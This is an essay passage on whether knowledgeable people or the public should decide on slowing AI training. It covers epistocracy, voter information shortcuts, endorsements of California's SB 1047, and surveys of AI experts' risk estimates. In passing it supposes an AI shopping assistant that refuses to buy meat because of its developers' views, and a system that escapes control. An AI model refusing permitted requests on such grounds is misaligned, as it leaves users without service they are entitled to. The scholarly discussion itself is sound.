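He concludes that a moderate epistocracy would be better than democracy with universal suffrage, though he would try it on a small scale first.

The competence principle applies to how people reach a decision, not to whether the decision is right. In one of Brennan's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug because a witch doctor found its name in some alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs his patient even if it is the right drug. Each decision has to be competent, so a good record on other decisions doesn't excuse an incompetent one. An electorate could therefore be fit to judge a government's record on prices but unfit to vote on a halt in AI training.

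The third step depends on evidence. Voters who are individually ignorant might still choose well as a group, but Brennan relies on Caplan and Althaus to argue that voters' errors don't cancel out. That evidence is mostly about economics and general politics. It is thinner for AI, where the public and the experts nearly agreed about regulation.

The comparison with juries also works less well for AI. A court can throw out an incompetent verdict and hold a new trial, and the defendant is presumed innocent until then. A vote on slowing AI has no neutral outcome like this. If Congress ignored an incompetent majority that wanted a halt, the companies would go on training, and their executives, whose competence no one has tested either, would decide how much risk everyone else had to bear. Brennan's principle covers only decisions backed by force, but he defends it partly because exposing people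 to undue risk is wrong, and companies can do that too.

### Five ways to give the knowledgeable more power

The simplest form of epistocracy is a voting exam. Brennan suggests using questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, or the US citizenship test. Under plural voting, which John Stuart Mill favoured, everyone can vote but some people, such as those with more education, get extra votes.

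An enfranchisement lottery, by contrast, doesn't require voters to know anything beforehand. Organisers pick a few citizens at random and give them the chance to study and discuss the issues, and only these citizens then elect the country's representatives. Claudio López-Guerra (2021) defends this idea against both democrats, who want everyone to vote, and epistocrats who think an exam would produce more competent voters.

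Brennan also describes an epistocratic council that could strike down laws but not make them. Anyone who passed a hard exam could join. Caplan has similarly proposed letting the president's Council of Economic Advisers veto "uneconomical" laws.

The last form, the simulated oracle, uses simulated informed opinion to govern. Everyone takes a test, and officials record each person's age, income, race and so on. In the version Kogelmann describes, those who pass vote on behalf of themselves and the people in their demographic group who failed. Officials could instead estimate statistically how everyone would vote if informed, as Althaus did for research.

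The choice between these forms can decide the result. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a one-year halt, and half of them are under 45. Among the 400 who pass a test on AI, 40% of the 300 people under 45 support the halt, as do 70% of the 100 older people. Among the 600 who fail, 50% of the 200 people under 45 support it, as do 55% of the 400 older people.

| Rule | Support for the halt | Result |
|---|---|---|
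| One person, one vote | 51% | Passes |
| Only those who pass the test vote | 47.5% | Fails |
| Those who pass get three votes each | 49.4% | Fails |
| Simulated oracle | 55% | Passes |

The exam and the oracle give opposite results because older people are half of the electorate but only a quarter of those who pass, and only the oracle restores their share to half. The lottery's result would depend on what its voters learned, and the veto's result on who sat on the council. So anyone who wants the knowledgeable to decide about AI still has to say which of these systems they mean, and why.

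### Whether knowing more gives someone the right to decide

The political philosopher David Estlund agrees with Brennan that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know more of the answers than others. But he denies that those who know more should therefore rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy, and in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what a man should eat and still have no right to make him eat it. Doctors' right to make decisions for us comes mainly from our consent, as Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*.

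Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. He argued that voters who impose a tariff interfere with consumers, and that a panel of economists that blocked it would be protecting those consumers. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses and that some bosses can be legitimate. His claim was only that knowing best doesn't make a boss legitimate. Caplan wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best is at least a better reason than "because there are more of us."

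Estlund needs a better argument than numbers, and he proposes an acceptability requirement. Nobody may have power over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, where "qualified" means roughly "reasonable." All reasonable people can accept that some voters are incompetent, but they will disagree about where to draw the line, so any exam that draws one fails the requirement. Caplan suspected that this defence of democracy was close to circular.

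Brennan replies to each of Estlund's objections. On the expert/boss fallacy, he says he only needs to claim that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. But once an exam has removed some voters, the rest make laws for everybody, and those who failed can still ask what gives the others the right to do so.

Brennan replies on acceptability by comparing the exam to a minimum voting age. Some 17-year-olds would vote better than many adults, so a reasonable person can object to a voting age of 18, but few people consider it a terrible injustice. Brennan thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as that, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. However, a 17-year-old waits at most a year, while someone bad at exams could fail all her life. Brennan says that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. On Downs's reasoning,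 though, few would make that effort for a vote with a tiny chance of changing the result.

In a later draft, *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), Estlund asks whether a large enough gap in competence could override people's claim to an equal say. He describes democracy as symmetrical subjection, meaning that we all have to obey laws other people make, but nobody has legal power over us that we don't also have over them. He supposes we have a right to this symmetry and compares it with the right to make our own mistakes. Parents may overrule a small child because the child's judgment is poor and overruling it prevents much worse errors. A similar exception could apply to voting, especially since a bad vote also harms other people. Estlund thinks democrats must answer this challenge and doesn't rule out that they can.

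The case for such an exception seems strongest for technical AI risk, because no error could be worse than human extinction. But it would also require experts who could reliably avoid that error, and forecasters' record on AI progress makes it doubtful that such experts exist. Peter argues more broadly in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions are often about complex questions on which nobody has robust enough expertise.

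### Hidden biases, and who writes the test

Even if an exam picks out people who know more, they could make worse decisions than the whole public if they share a bias that the exam doesn't measure. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. He worries that those who pass might be mostly of one class, race or sex, and have prejudices or blind spots that outweigh their knowledge. He doesn't, however, think each social group is automatically entitled to an equal share of power.

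Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, explains how this could happen even to people who mean well. They may not know how a law affects people whose lives differ from theirs, and if they all passed the same exam, they are more likely to be ignorant of the same things. Elections imperfectly pass this information on to politicians and give them a reason to listen. Members of an unelected council would have less reason to listen and would be a more attractive target for lobbyists.

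Brennan compares the exam with medical training. He says that if past oppression keeps members of some groups out of medical school, the injustice is the oppression, not the rule that surgeons need a degree. This is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't answer the worry about bad decisions. Surgeons and their patients nearly always want the same result from an operation, but voters from different groups often want different things from a law.

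In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection, and that the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions when applied to the others. The lottery and the simulated oracle seem most likely to escape it, since both can keep every group at its proper size. But the oracle would have the same problem with hidden traits as Bartels' method. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy* argues that similar objections would count against some democratic institutions and reforms. Turnout may be an example, because older and richer Americans are more likely to vote.

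Someone also has to decide what the exam should cover. Brennan would give all citizens an equal vote on this, because he thinks people are better at saying what makes someone an expert than at recognising the best experts. He admits that the ruling party might still use the exam to exclude its opponents, that interest groups would fight to control the agency in charge, and that the places that most need a good exam are the least likely to run one well. He thinks public anger about disenfranchisement might keep the agency honest, and he suggests starting with a relatively uncorrupt state such as New Hampshire.

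Kogelmann objects that even if the officials were honest, a well-informed electorate could vote to take the property of everyone who had failed the exam. A competent voter therefore also needs the motivation to act morally, and an exam can't test for it, because selfish people would lie. Indirect signs are not much better. Giving to charity, for example, may show generosity or a wish to pay less tax.

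### Who would count as knowledgeable about AI

If Congress held a referendum on a one-year halt and let only people who know about AI vote, whoever defined "knowledgeable" could largely decide the result. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the high scorers were the most worried about extinction, while about half of the people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. The halt might well pass if voters were chosen by a quiz, but it might fail if they were chosen by profession.

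Many specialists also work for AI companies or own shares in them. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, notes that a few companies and research institutions do most of the development. A researcher whose shares would lose half their value in a halt has a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to find the evidence for a halt weak. But excluding such people would mean losing those who have seen the unreleased models. Their interests don't all favour speed either, since a company in the lead might profit from a rule that held back its rivals, and more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A sensible compromise would be to let them give evidence, with their interests disclosed, but not to give them extra votes.

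Even a specialist with no conflict of interest is an authority on only part of the question, because technical skill doesn't make her an expert on diplomacy or values. Her opinion of AI might also depend partly on who she is. Most of the AI experts Pew surveyed were men, and the men were much more optimistic than the women. The demographic objection may therefore apply more to AI experts than to most other experts.

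Ter-Minassian also sets out the case for expert leadership. Scientists establish facts by evidence and not by voting, the public hears distorted accounts of AI, and the technology moves faster than democracies can deliberate. She gives COVID-19 lockdowns as an example of expertise overriding public opinion. But lockdowns also traded liberty against health, and in most democracies elected politicians ordered them after hearing from epidemiologists. The argument about speed is good while AI moves this fast, but it doesn't count against a slowdown, which would give people more time to deliberate. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, criticises the tendency to take a "technocratic shortcut" and deny that such decisions are political.

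### Letting AI systems decide

An epistocrat might eventually prefer an AI to any human expert. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by such an AI. Some of them plausibly don't, since the AI would own no shares and nobody would have to sort voters into competent and incompetent.

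Donahue also objects that a people that lets somebody else decide has too little opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement together, an objection he thinks applies to every form of epistocracy. If he is right, a country that worked out for itself how to handle AI would have done something valuable, even if a machine could have found a slightly better policy. This gives the public-time argument some support that doesn't depend on better results. But if obeying the machine would greatly reduce the chance of extinction, most people would probably give up the achievement. In practice, though, they would have to be sure the AI was safe before letting it decide how careful to be about AI.

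*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligent ruler would also fail John Rawls's test of legitimacy, which requires justifications that citizens can follow. A weaker system could still help them make up their own minds. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recommends using AI-assisted accounts of what a community thinks to help its members understand themselves, but warns against making those accounts binding. Legislators could likewise treat simulated informed opinion as evidence, not as a substitute for votes.

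Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask instead who should choose the values that AI systems follow. In an epistocratic approach, developers consult moral experts or theories, while in a democratic one they let the people affected decide. Some common training methods are compatible with either approach. For example, a developer can train a model to follow a written list of principles whether philosophers or voters wrote it.

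If experts could prove that their values were correct, that would justify building them into everybody's AI, but Steingrüber and Baum argue that moral uncertainty rules out such proof. Democrats hope to supply the missing justification by giving everyone a say. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for this is that it would prevent illegitimate coercion. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers think eating meat is wrong. A customer who can use another assistant or go to the butcher is free to ignore their opinion. If everyone had to shop through the same assistant, the developers would be coercing her.

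Democrats would then have to show that this coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that an epistocratic approach couldn't avoid it, for instance by ensuring that people can choose among several differently aligned assistants. All three are hard to show. Some people may reject the voting rules themselves, and the principles that everyone accepts may be too vague to guide an AI. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgment with public participation.

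The coercion argument is stronger for a slowdown than for a shopping assistant. A customer can't get a more capable system if the law has stopped everyone from building it, and she can't opt out of the danger if a company builds one that escapes control. Banning such systems and allowing them both impose something on everyone, so offering a range of products won't solve the problem.

### Whether trusting experts makes waiting pointless

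*Technocracy vs populism* (freedomandutility, 2021) complained that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had come to favour technocracy without thinking it through. The post defined "technocracy" as policymaking based on expert opinion, which is narrower than Friedman's use, and "populism" as policymaking based on public opinion. It argued that experts are more likely to be right but may serve their own interests, and that public opinion includes a wider range of moral views. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to follow the public, while a large difference between good and bad policies is a reason to follow the experts, and decisions about existential risk involve both.

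A commenter called Taymon replied that the question has no general answer and that people should judge each policy separately. Taymon also doubted that public opinion was a good guide, citing a poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted aggressive action on climate change but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax.

freedomandutility also suggested that experts could try to persuade the public instead of lobbying policymakers. If they succeeded, the two groups would agree more, and it would matter less which one a government followed. But persuasion takes time, so even someone who trusts the experts completely could want a delay in which the public catches up.

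This is one reason to separate two conclusions that people often run together, that experts should decide and that waiting for the public is pointless. The second depends on who will actually have power, not on who should. Suppose experts would be right about a halt 80% of the time, and the public 55% of the time now and 65% after a year's delay. If there is an even chance that Congress follows the public instead of the experts, the year raises the chance of a correct decision from 67.5% to 72.5%. The public's learning helps even though the experts remain better judges, and it would add nothing to accuracy only if Congress were certain to ignore the public. A gain of five points may or may not be worth a year's delay.

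Public learning could also matter in an epistocracy. With a voting exam, people who studied during a slowdown could qualify to vote. The lottery's winners would need months to prepare, and the simulated oracle would work better if more people in every group knew something about AI. Only the veto council could do most of its work while everyone else stayed ignorant, and even its members might need time to study a new kind of system. If a delay would teach voters nothing, that might be a reason not to wait for them, but it wouldn't give anyone else the right to rule.

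A country can also use expert judgment without giving experts the final say. Suppose Congress creates an AI regulator, sets a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe, and lets the regulator's engineers stop any training run that exceeds it. The engineers have power that other citizens lack, but everyone has an equal vote for the legislators, who set the limit, control the agency's budget and can repeal the law. Citizens consent to the engineers' power much as a patient consents to a doctor's treatment. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that well-designed representative democracies already allow particularly competent people to govern, while avoiding both the demographic objection and the disagreement about who is competent.

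Vandamme defines epistocracy as a system in which people have unequal power to choose their rulers and the rulers don't answer equally to everyone. He treats unelected bodies that answer to elected ones as a borderline case, and notes that central banks are epistocratic under a wider definition. But if elected legislators can overrule or abolish an AI regulator, citizens keep their equal share of the final say. They would lose it to a council of AI experts whose veto no legislature could override, even if the experts were honest and capable.

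The regulator would have to be accountable in practice as well as in law. If it took its staff and data from the companies, and no legislator could tell when it was failing, the power to abolish it would do little to hold it accountable. Voters wouldn't need to understand its tests, but someone independent would. Voters would have to hear about serious problems and care about them. They would also need to hear about smaller incidents and near misses, because the first disaster might be irreversible.

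## Testing whether information shortcuts lead to informed choices

A voter who can't understand an AI regulator's tests might still judge the regulator by who praises it and who attacks it. If information shortcuts like this work well, the public would need to learn far less during a slowdown than results from a quiz on AI would suggest.

In *Acquiring Data*, a chapter of *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), the political scientist Samuel Popkin accepts Downs's point that studying policy is hardly ever worth the effort, but thinks voters can manage with what they learn for other reasons. Shoppers notice inflation and home buyers follow interest rates, and they then learn from the news what the government has to do with them.

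Popkin also thinks quizzes about legislation miss much of what voters know. When Harry Truman beat Thomas Dewey in 1948, almost seven in ten American adults couldn't say whether Taft-Hartley, a law to curb trade unions, was good or bad. But voters who supported the law chose Dewey by 82% to 12%, and those who opposed it chose Truman by 77% to 14%. About a quarter of the electorate mentioned Truman's ties to unions when asked why people voted for him. A voter who knew only that Truman sided with the unions knew most of what she needed. Still, the voters with an opinion on the law were the better-informed minority, so the figures don't show that everyone else voted as they would have if informed.

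People learn about chatbots in daily life, but not much about technical AI risk, so they would depend more on endorsements for that subject. To use an endorsement, a voter needs to know which side a group is on and whether she usually agrees with it.

### The 1988 insurance initiatives

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing propositions about car insurance. Rates were high and rising, the legislature was deadlocked, and neither party had backed any of the proposals. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, partly through groups that appeared to represent consumers. Trial lawyers spent about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million.

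Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll in a single city to study how voters coped. He quizzed them on which propositions would introduce no-fault insurance, give discounts to good drivers, limit lawyers' fees or stop insurers from discriminating by neighbourhood, and asked whether they knew the industry's position on each proposition. He compared three groups: voters who did well on the quiz and knew the industry's position, voters who did badly but knew it, and voters who did badly and didn't know it. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the votes of the two groups that did badly were from those of the group that did well.

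| Proposition | Poorly informed, knew the industry's position | Poorly informed, didn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 |

On Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported, poorly informed voters who knew one piece of information voted almost exactly like well-informed voters, while those who didn't know it voted nothing like the well informed.

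The match is less impressive than it looks because the quiz was too easy to pass. Lupia's scoring treated many blank answers as correct, and about half of people ticking boxes at random would have counted as well informed. The pattern is weaker but still holds if wrong answers score minus one and blanks score zero. People who knew only the industry's position were then three to eight points from the well informed, and people who knew neither were 11 to 36 points away.

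The comparison is also partly circular, because both of the groups that matched knew where the industry stood. If everybody who knew this voted against the insurers, the groups would match whether or not those votes were good for the voters. Lupia's result suggests that the facts added little once a voter had the cue, but it doesn't show that the cue led people to the right choice.

Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, tested this with an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008. Proposition 7 would have required California's utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Interviewers asked voters whether they wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, then several minutes later asked how they had voted. As in 1988, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted like people who knew basic facts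 about it. But neither group voted in line with its stated preferences more often than people who knew nothing.

About 26% of the sample voted against their stated preference. Most of them wanted more renewable energy but voted no, perhaps because voters who are unsure about a complicated measure reject it to be safe. Some may have thought Proposition 7 was a bad way to get renewable energy, in which case they made no mistake. But if unsure voters do tend to vote no, a referendum to impose or lift a halt on AI training would start at a disadvantage.

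### When a speaker is worth believing

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when a listener can learn from someone who might be lying. Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, sets out their argument. A voter has to choose between two options and doesn't know which is better for her. A speaker tells her that one of them is "better" or "worse." Let k be the chance that the speaker knows the answer, and c the chance that he wants what she wants. In a simplified version, where she starts with no idea either way, a knowledgeable friend tells her the truth, a knowledgeable opponent lies, and an ignorant speaker is right half the time. If she follows the advice, then

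chance of being right = 1/2 + k(c − 1/2)

If a speaker has a 90% chance of knowing which choice is better (k) and an 80% chance of sharing the voter's interests (c), a voter who follows his endorsement chooses correctly 77% of the time. If k is zero or c is 50%, following him is no better than tossing a coin. Lupia and McCubbins similarly prove for their full model that, without outside safeguards, a speaker can persuade a listener only if she thinks he may know something and is more likely than not to share her interests. If Friedman is right that nobody can predict what policies will do, k is close to zero for everyone, and no endorsement is much use.

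Safeguards can make up for a lack of shared interests. Suppose an AI company knows the answer 90% of the time but has a 30% chance of wanting what the voter wants. A voter who followed its advice would be right 32% of the time. If an independent checker replaces the company's statement with the truth in 60% of cases, this rises to 73%. A large enough penalty for lying can also make a speaker believable. So can spending a lot of time or money to be heard, because it shows that the result matters to the speaker.

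The insurers' spending helps explain the insurance vote. Voters usually can't learn from an opponent by doing the opposite of what he recommends, because an opponent who expects this will change his recommendation. But the insurers could hardly pretend to want a proposition while spending millions to defeat it. Their position was therefore informative even to voters who distrusted them, provided those voters could tell which advertisements the insurers had paid for.

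Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory in a laboratory, where people earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. They had an adviser who might not know the result and who sometimes earned money when they guessed wrong. Lupia reports that in a range of such experiments, people could choose competently without detailed knowledge. In a survey of 1,464 people, the researchers told most respondents that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk-show host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal one, supported or opposed spending more on prisons. Lupia concludes that the most important factors were whether people thought the host knew about the subject and agreed with them, not whether they shared his ideology.

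Being persuaded takes only a belief that the speaker is knowledgeable and on one's side. Choosing well requires the belief to be true. A voter could therefore put five questions to an endorsement:

1. Do I know who is really behind it?
2. Does the endorser know what the policy would do?
3. Does the endorser want the results that I want?
4. If not, is there a check, a penalty for lying or a costly signal that makes the endorsement informative anyway?
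5. How do I know that my answers are right?

The last question is the hardest for someone new to a subject. Lupia's doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), had already shown that rational voters who lack the right information can choose the option that leads to the outcome they like least. Well-funded interests can exploit this.

### Why shortcuts help some voters and hurt others

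To test whether shortcuts improve decisions, researchers need a way to tell a good vote from a bad one. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk call a vote "correct" if it is the one the person would have cast with full information. The standard comes from the voter's own values, so a socialist and a libertarian can vote for different candidates and both vote correctly.

Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, ran mock presidential campaigns with 657 adults who were not college students. Headings such as a candidate's name and "stand on defense spending" scrolled down a computer screen, six at a time, and participants clicked on those they wanted to read. Advertisements interrupted them every few minutes. As in a real campaign, there was always more to read than anyone had time for.

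The researchers worked out each person's correct vote from a questionnaire about their politics and a record of their clicks. They assumed a topic mattered to a voter if she looked it up for at least two candidates. They then scored every candidate on each of her topics, from −1 (the worst fit with her views) to +1 (the best), and averaged the scores. Suppose she cared about crime and group endorsements. If Smith scored 0.8 and −0.2, and Jones scored 0.1 and 0.3, Smith would average 0.3 and Jones 0.2, so her correct vote would be for Smith.

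In the primary elections, politically sophisticated people who relied heavily on party, ideology and endorsements were 20 percentage points more likely to vote correctly than those who didn't. Among unsophisticated people, those who relied heavily on the same shortcuts were 21 points less likely to vote correctly. An expert can infer a good deal from a label such as "liberal" or a group's endorsement, but a novice may draw the wrong conclusions from it.

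Shortcuts could mislead the experts too. Relying on party labels raised their chance of a correct vote from about 55% to 81% when the other party's candidate had views typical of that party, but lowered it from 77% to 58% when the candidate combined very liberal and very conservative positions. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* discusses "ecological rationality," the idea that a shortcut should be judged by how well it fits the setting where people use it. By that standard, a party label is a good guide only while the party's politicians mostly agree.

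These results don't prove that shortcuts made the novices' choices worse. People decided for themselves how much to use shortcuts, and those who relied on them most may have differed in other ways. Party labels also don't help people choose between candidates in the same primary, so some novices may have wasted time on them. The campaign lasted only about half an hour, and participants had nobody to talk to, while a real voter could ask a friend what an endorsement meant.

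Outside the laboratory, *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) used national surveys to estimate that an average of about 75% of voters chose correctly in the nine elections from 1972 to 2004. The share ranged from just under 51% in 1980 to just over 85% in 2004. Strong attachment to a party raised the chance of a correct vote by about 22 points, and it helped knowledgeable people most. An average of 75% is respectable, since a coin toss between two candidates would be correct half the time. But presidential elections have the best-known candidates and the clearest party labels, and a ballot measure on AI might have neither.

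Novices could use endorsements well without becoming machine learning researchers, but they would need to learn who the endorsers are, how they make their money and what they have been right about before. That might take an hour or two instead of fifty, and a slowdown would give the endorsers time to build a record long enough to judge.

But the people who supply the signals have aims of their own. Kuklinski and Quirk (2000), in *Reconsidering the Rational Public*, are among the best-known critics of the hopeful view of shortcuts. Kuklinski and colleagues (2001), in *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence*, write that such critics think American politics gives citizens considerably less help than advocates of shortcuts suppose. Political scientists borrowed the idea of shortcuts from psychologists, who have put more emphasis on the biases that shortcuts cause. A misleading endorsement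 can also lead millions of people into the same error, so their errors won't cancel out.

### Following a leader in either direction

Donald Trump's first presidential campaign let researchers separate loyalty to a party leader from agreement with his policies, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) told some people about his liberal statements and others about his conservative ones. For example, they told one group that Trump supported raising the minimum wage to over $10 an hour and asked whether people in the group supported it too, while a control group got the question without his name (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology*). Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him, whether the position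 was liberal or conservative.

If the same leader can move similar people either towards a policy or away from it, his endorsement can't be leading them to their informed view in both cases, though it can be sensible to follow a leader who knows more than you do. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* notes that Barber and Pope found this effect among Republicans and, more weakly, among Democrats who heard Barack Obama's positions.

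People become more careful when they suspect the leader's motives. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party's endorsement significantly less if they also heard that lobbyists or donors were behind it. Voters therefore seem able to use the checklist's question about shared interests when somebody gives them the information.

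### Applying the checklist to a California AI bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped to sponsor it, and Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Suppose the bill had gone to a referendum, and a voter who worried about technical AI risk had looked at three of these positions.

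| Question | OpenAI (against) | Center for AI Safety (for) | Anthropic (cautiously for) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear who is speaking? | Yes | Only to people who know the group | Yes, though fewer people knew the company |
| Does it know what the bill would do? | To its own business, yes | It knows the risks better than the business effects | To its own business, yes |
| Does it want what she wants? | Partly, but it would bear some of the costs | Probably | Partly, but it would bear some of the costs |
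| Is there a safeguard? | Little beyond its reputation | Little beyond its reputation | It supported a law that would bind it |

Anthropic's position is probably the most informative of the three, because a company has a reason to oppose rules on itself. It isn't conclusive, since a company might accept a rule that it expects to hurt its rivals more. The Center for AI Safety's interests are the closest to the voter's, unless the voter mainly wants faster medical research.

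She can learn less from OpenAI's opposition than Californians could from the insurers' opposition in 1988. When a law cuts insurance premiums, drivers gain much of what insurers lose, so the insurers' opposition is a fair sign that drivers will benefit. A safety law can be expensive for AI companies without making anyone safer. Their opposition is therefore good evidence that a bill would cost them something, but weak evidence about whether it would reduce the risk. Endorsements of AI policy are most useful when they show who would pay, or when endorsers have something to lose by giving them. They are less useful for judging whether a halt would work, especially when specialists with no obvious stake contradict each other. A statement from a citizens' panel might be a better guide to shared interests, since its members would have no special interest to promote.

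Party labels would have been almost no help with this bill. A Democrat wrote it, a Democratic-controlled legislature passed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it after Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States. Support for regulating AI did not differ clearly between left and right, but it was higher among people who saw AI as risky.

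This may be changing, now that Trump and Jeffries have taken opposite sides on slowing AI. If their parties follow them, voters will soon be able to guess from a candidate's party how the candidate would vote on a halt, but Barber and Pope's results suggest that many voters would also take their own opinions from the party label. Because endorsements spread faster than evidence, a slowdown could leave the public more divided on AI before it left them better informed. If Trump changed his mind, many of his supporters might change theirs without learning anything about the risk.

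Lupia suggests publicising endorsements and making it easier to "follow the money." Burnett and colleagues would put more of the key information on the ballot. Both would be cheap ways to prepare for a vote on AI, and Robison's experiments suggest that naming the donors would make people less willing to follow their party blindly. But Lau and Redlawsk warn that more cues would mainly help people who already understand politics. A ballot that listed the Center for AI Safety as a supporter would also have to explain what the group is and who funds it.

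## Following expert cues when AI experts disagree

When California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it and Yann LeCun opposed it. The three had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same line of research. A voter who wanted to follow the experts would have had to choose between them. By Lupia and McCubbins's conditions, she should follow an expert who knows the answer and shares her goals, but to judge which of them knows the answer, she would need much of the knowledge she hoped to get from them.

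### How far apart AI experts are

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Roughly 40% of the researchers in this survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

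Individual experts are even further apart. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

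The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave far lower figures in May and June 2026. Even if AI progress is rapid, its median expert sees a 1% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 5% chance by 2050. Williams's figure is 70 times the panel's 1%, although extinction is a much worse outcome than the one the panel forecast.

Some of the gap comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that experts often leave out the time period, and that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power. Williams also assumed that nobody slows AI down, so a colleague who expects a slowdown could share his view of the danger and still give a much lower number. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, since the 1,321 researchers in 2023 all answered the same question and still disagreed.

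A larger survey gives a different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use and 7.1% about jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. They may be right, but a person's top worry doesn't show how likely they think it is. A researcher could believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name disinformation, because disinformation is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, and some of those who named malicious use may have had biological weapons in mind.

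The same survey found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Researchers can hold this view and still think the risks are large. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

Few of the researchers invited to these surveys took part, and those who did may be unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for the group's 2023 survey and 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. The two lower figures differ because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, but only about 4% gave answers that the researchers used. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic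 Risks*, she says she suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those who are keen to be heard. People who worry about extinction may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

The larger surveys are also old by the standards of AI. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that researchers answered O'Donovan's questions before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Fewer would probably agree now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

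### What they agree on

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about what to do. In Field's survey, 43% of experts thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% held both views. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. According to Gizmodo, researchers in the 2023 survey also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, but they were split on whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

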